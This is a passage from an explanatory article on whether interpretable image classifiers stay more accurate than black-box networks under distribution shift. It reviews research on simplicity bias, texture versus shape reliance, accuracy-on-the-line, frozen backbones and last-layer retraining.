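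All these figures assume that the network recognises its cues perfectly. If it recognised the feet correctly in only 80% of images, the restricted rule's accuracy in the first scenario would fall from 90% to $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 74\%$. That would still be more accurate than relying on the background after the shift, but the constraint would lower accuracy on familiar images by 21 points instead of 5.

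### Simple does not mean robust

A simpler model is not necessarily more robust, even though it has less room to learn spurious correlations. In the first scenario, the most accurate tree with a single test checks whether the picture contains water. That tree is very easy to read, but it is the one whose accuracy collapses under the shift.

Deep networks seem to have a similar bias. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) counted a feature as simpler if a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to make the best use of it. They built data in which a single threshold on one number predicted the class 95% of the time. Each of the other numbers predicted the class perfectly, but the two classes alternated along it in seven bands. Networks trained on these data reached about 95% test accuracy. When Shah and colleagues randomised the simple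 number, accuracy dropped to 50%, so the networks had not used any of the perfect features. When trained without the simple number, the same networks reached 100%.

This is worse than the bird example, where the background was the best predictor in training. Here, a constraint that kept the model from using the simple feature would have raised accuracy both on familiar data and after a shift.

The result also appeared with images. Shah and colleagues stacked a handwritten zero on a photograph of a car, or a handwritten one on a photograph of a truck. Four standard networks classified the pairs by the digit alone, and randomising the photographs made no difference. Yet one of these networks could distinguish the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs.

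Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that there is no general and rigorous definition of a feature, so researchers demonstrate the bias on artificial datasets like these, where they have defined the features themselves. It is less certain how extreme the bias is on ordinary photographs. But the harm may not require an obvious shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that networks can do worse on a group merely because it is more complex for them than the others, even with balanced data.

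### Texture and shape

Texture is the best-known candidate for a simple feature in real images. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, while a ResNet-50 chose the texture 77.9% of the time.

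Repainting all of ImageNet in the styles of random paintings discourages a network from relying on texture, because it destroys the original textures and mostly keeps the shapes. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images chose shape 81% of the time when shape and texture conflicted, and it handled almost every kind of distortion except blur better than the usual network. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet was 60.2%, against 76.1% for the usual network. Training on both sets and then fine-tuning on ordinary images raised accuracy to 76.7%.

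The repainted images also put BagNets, which add up evidence from small patches, through a shift that should hurt them. All figures are top-5 accuracy:

| Network | ImageNet | Repainted images, trained on ImageNet | Repainted images, trained on repainted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 16.4% | 79.0% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4% | 4.2% | 48.9% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.3% | 2.5% | 29.3% |
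| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0% | 1.4% | 10.0% |

With 33-pixel patches, the interpretable BagNet is 6.5 points less accurate than an unconstrained model on ordinary images and 12.2 points less accurate after the shift. Even with training on the repainted images, it trails by 30 points. The patch limit that makes the BagNet readable excludes overall shape, which is the invariant feature here, and keeps texture, which is the spurious one. This is the reverse of the argument for interpretability, in which the constraint removes spurious features and keeps invariant ones.

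Researchers now dispute whether ordinary networks depend on texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) criticize Geirhos's experiment because its pictures spread the texture over the background as well as the object, and because people answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes. They instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured the remaining accuracy. A ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away the texture and 83% when they cut the picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the squares. It kept only 28% with a 6-by-6 grid, which also breaks up local shapes. With the 6-by-6 grid, people kept 76% and a ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe kept 62%.

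*Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) observes that the two experiments measure different things. A network may follow texture when texture and shape conflict and still need local shape more than texture on normal photographs. The paper also warns that the effects of shuffling and smoothing are not directly comparable, since one may destroy more information about the class than the other. Which feature a constraint should remove depends on the domain. Burgert and colleagues found that models for medical images depended more on colour and models for satellite images more on texture, so a constraint that favours shape could remove what those models need.

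### Accuracy before and after the shift

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested whether simple models generally keep more of their accuracy under shift than complex ones, using more than 3,000 models and several kinds of shift. When each model's accuracy after the shift was plotted against its accuracy before it, the points fell almost exactly on a line for many datasets. The line explained 99.6% of the variation for models trained on ImageNet and tested on a newly collected version of it, and 98.4% for satellite images from later years.

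Logistic regression, nearest neighbours and other classical methods lay on the same line as deep networks. They were less accurate before the shift and correspondingly less accurate after it, so their simplicity did not make them more robust.

The line is straight only after a change of scale. If $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, which turns 50% into 0, 90% into 1.28 and 95% into 1.64, the relation in their theoretical model is approximately

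$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy after}) \approx s\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy before})$$

With a slope $s$ of 0.7, as in one of the simulations, a black box with 95% accuracy would fall to about 87.5% and an interpretable model with 90% to about 81.5%. The accuracy gap would grow from 5 to 6 points. On shifts like these, we should by default expect a less accurate interpretable model to stay less accurate, and a constraint is useful only if it lifts the model above the line.

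That might happen when a shift violates the theory's assumption that shifts move the data in a random direction unrelated to the model. If a background stops predicting the label, for example, the data shift in exactly the direction the black box relies on, and the theory does not cover that case.

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions to the relation between accuracy before and after a shift. On slides of tumour tissue from a new hospital, models with 95% accuracy before the shift scored from about 50% to 95% after it. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images weakened the relation considerably, and on photographs from wildlife cameras, networks pre-trained on ImageNet followed a different line from networks trained from scratch. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports that when many training labels are wrong and a spurious feature is present, among networks that fit the training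 set exactly, those with higher accuracy before the shift have lower accuracy after it. Stopping the training early restored the usual positive relation.

*ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025), a more recent comparison, looks for the same pattern within a single test set. It uses a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's features to find the visual concepts in ImageNet, then separates the concepts that define a class from those that only accompany it. For leatherback sea turtles, the shell is a defining concept, and the beach, which appears in about 75% of the training pictures, is an accompanying one. Each class's test images are then split into four groups, according to whether the defining and accompanying concepts are each stronger or weaker than usual.

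All 34 models tested were most accurate on the typical images, where both kinds of concept were strong, and least accurate on those where both were weak. Models that did better on the typical images also tended to do better on the atypical ones, and the most accurate model overall, ConvNeXt-Large, was also the most accurate on the hardest group. The same pattern appeared with sketches. The models were standard networks such as VGG, ResNet and vision transformers, so the comparison does not test interpretability directly. But it does not support the idea that the most accurate black boxes do better because they rely on accompanying features such as the beach.

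### Frozen and fine-tuned backbones

Many interpretable models use a frozen backbone, while the black-box models they are compared with have had all their weights fine-tuned. This alone can produce a large difference in accuracy under shift. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared frozen and fully fine-tuned backbones on ten distribution shifts, without using any interpretability method.

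| Training | Average accuracy before the shift | Average accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probe | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probe, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Compared with fine-tuning, the linear probe was 2.2 points less accurate on familiar images and 6.9 points more accurate after the shift. Its advantage after the shift was largest on DomainNet, where the networks learned from sketches and then classified photographs, clip art and paintings. The probe got 79.7% there and fine-tuning got 55.5%.

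Kumar and colleagues attribute this to how fine-tuning changes features. Suppose the correct output is $2x_1 + 2x_2$ and the pre-trained backbone computes $x_1 + x_2$, so the final layer only has to multiply by 2. In the training data, $x_2$ is always 0. A linear probe learns the factor 2 and is correct on all inputs. Fine-tuning adjusts both the final factor $v$ and the backbone's weight $b_1$ on $x_1$. If both start at 1, they rise at the same rate until their product is 2, at $v = b_1 = \sqrt{2}$. The backbone's weight on $x_2$ stays at 1 because its gradient is zero when $x_2 = 0$. The fine-tuned model therefore computes $2x_1 + 1.41x_2$, which fits the training data perfectly but gives $x_2$ too little weight. For $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, it outputs 3.41 instead of 4.

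If fine-tuning instead starts from the probe's factor of 2, there is no error to correct, so the backbone doesn't change. This is why probing first and then fine-tuning did best on both averages.

Freezing the backbone helps only if its features are good and the shift is large. With a weaker backbone, fine-tuning beat a linear probe by 71% to 66% accuracy after a shift between kinds of animal. On a close copy of the CIFAR-10 test set, fine-tuning beat the probe by 92.3% to 82.7%. Fine-tuning with a better loss can also beat freezing, as it did for Lyou and colleagues on DomainBed. But when an interpretable model on frozen features beats a fine-tuned network after a large shift, a linear probe might have beaten that network too.

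### Retraining only the last layer

A black-box model trained on Waterbirds may already have learned what a waterbird looks like. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained ordinary networks on data with different degrees of correlation between bird and background, then tested them on the same kind of birds against plain grey (*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*).

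| Background matches the bird in training | Worst group, normal test images | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Always | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network trained without any images of waterbirds on land recognised the birds about as well as the others did once the background was removed. Its features described the bird adequately, but its final layer gave too much weight to the background.

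Kirichenko and colleagues therefore kept the backbone and fitted a new final layer on a small set of images with equal numbers of each of the four combinations of bird and background. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. AIM's best variant reached a similar 92.2% on the worst group with a newer backbone and a mask-based architecture. The comparison is not quite even because fitting the new final layer required images with labelled backgrounds, whereas AIM's masks were trained with class labels alone.

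The same treatment works less well for texture. Refitting the last layer of an ImageNet network on a mixture of ordinary and repainted images raised its accuracy on drawings, sculptures and other renditions from 23.8% to 27.2%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary images by 1.5 points. Kirichenko and colleagues also measured the network that Geirhos and colleagues had trained on both kinds of image and then fine-tuned. It was more robust than the standard network but did not choose shape over texture more often, so a stronger preference for shape cannot explain its greater robustness.

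The experiments also qualify the result of Shah and colleagues. With stacked pictures like theirs, the network still learned features of the photograph below when the digit matched the class 95% or 99% of the time, and a new final layer could use them. When the digit matched every time and the photograph was as complex as one of a car or a truck, a new final layer could not recover the photograph's class well, so the backbone itself has to change.

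Medical images may be harder as well. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested last-layer retraining on realistic medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They found that it can improve accuracy on the worst group, but the model remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

Fixes for spurious correlations often lower accuracy on ordinary images, whether or not they involve interpretability. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports this effect in two vision-language models, which answer questions about images. As the models were trained on a greater variety of spurious correlations, they became better at resisting kinds absent from their training but less accurate on images without spurious correlations.

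### What produces the gain

An interpretable model may do well under shift because of its extra labels, frozen features, regularisation (any restriction that reduces overfitting), or the assumptions about the image that the constraint encodes. Only the last explanation supports the claim that interpretability helps.

Labels can help a network a lot without making any part of it readable. Makar and colleagues use background labels to penalise a network when its features differ between, say, land and water. Like Enouen and Galhotra, they also weight the images to make the class label and background independent. For linear models, they prove that with these weights the penalty rules out many models but keeps the best one whose error does not depend on the background. Training therefore needs fewer examples, even when there is no shortcut to remove. Without the weights, the penalty introduces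 a bias. If most waterbirds appear on water, penalising any difference in features between water and land also penalises part of the difference between waterbirds and landbirds.

A constraint can also help by regularising the network. *Contextual Explanation Networks* (2017) describes networks that choose a small linear model for each input and then predict with it. These networks came close to their full accuracy with much less training data, which the paper attributes to the regularising effect of predicting through an explanation. Ordinary training settings may also affect robustness. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports that large learning rates make networks more robust to spurious correlations.

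Some experiments do suggest that content matters. *VisFIS* (2022) uses labels for the important image regions to train models that answer questions about images, and the gains vanished when those labels were random. Most of that effect came from one of the method's four objectives, which trains the model to answer from the marked regions alone. Randomising the labels for another objective, which trains the model to ignore changes elsewhere, did no harm, so that objective apparently does not need meaningful labels. In *Tell me why!* (2021), artificial agents learned to pick the odd one out when they also had to produce explanations. Without explanations they failed, even with another training signal that provided far more supervision at every step.

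Separating these causes for an image classifier would take several models with the same backbone, images and amount of tuning. The accuracies below are hypothetical:

| Model | Accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|
| Black box, fine-tuned | 50% |
| Black box, frozen backbone with a small trainable network on top | 58% |
| The same, with concept labels as a side task | 64% |
| Concept bottleneck on the frozen backbone, attribute lists swapped between species | 60% |
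| Concept bottleneck on the frozen backbone, true attribute lists | 67% |

Of the 17-point difference between the first and last rows, 8 points come from freezing the backbone, 6 from the labels and 3 from the bottleneck itself. Reporting only those two rows would make the concepts appear responsible for all 17. The bottleneck with swapped lists has the same size and shape as the real one but the wrong names, and it scores 7 points lower. The meaning of the concepts therefore matters in this example, and the gain is not just regularisation. For a region constraint, the equivalent control would be random masks of the same size.

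Koh and colleagues ran the side-task control on ordinary photographs but not on TravelingBirds, and Zunino and colleagues did not try random masks. A comparison that tunes the interpretable model on images with balanced backgrounds also needs a black box whose last layer was trained on the same images.

Accuracy alone cannot show whether the constraint works as intended. Lee and colleagues stress that two models can behave identically while one relies on a sound mechanism and the other on a brittle one, and they ask for falsifiable claims about how a model works. For a bottleneck, one such test is to put the same bird on a new background and check whether the score for webbed feet changes.
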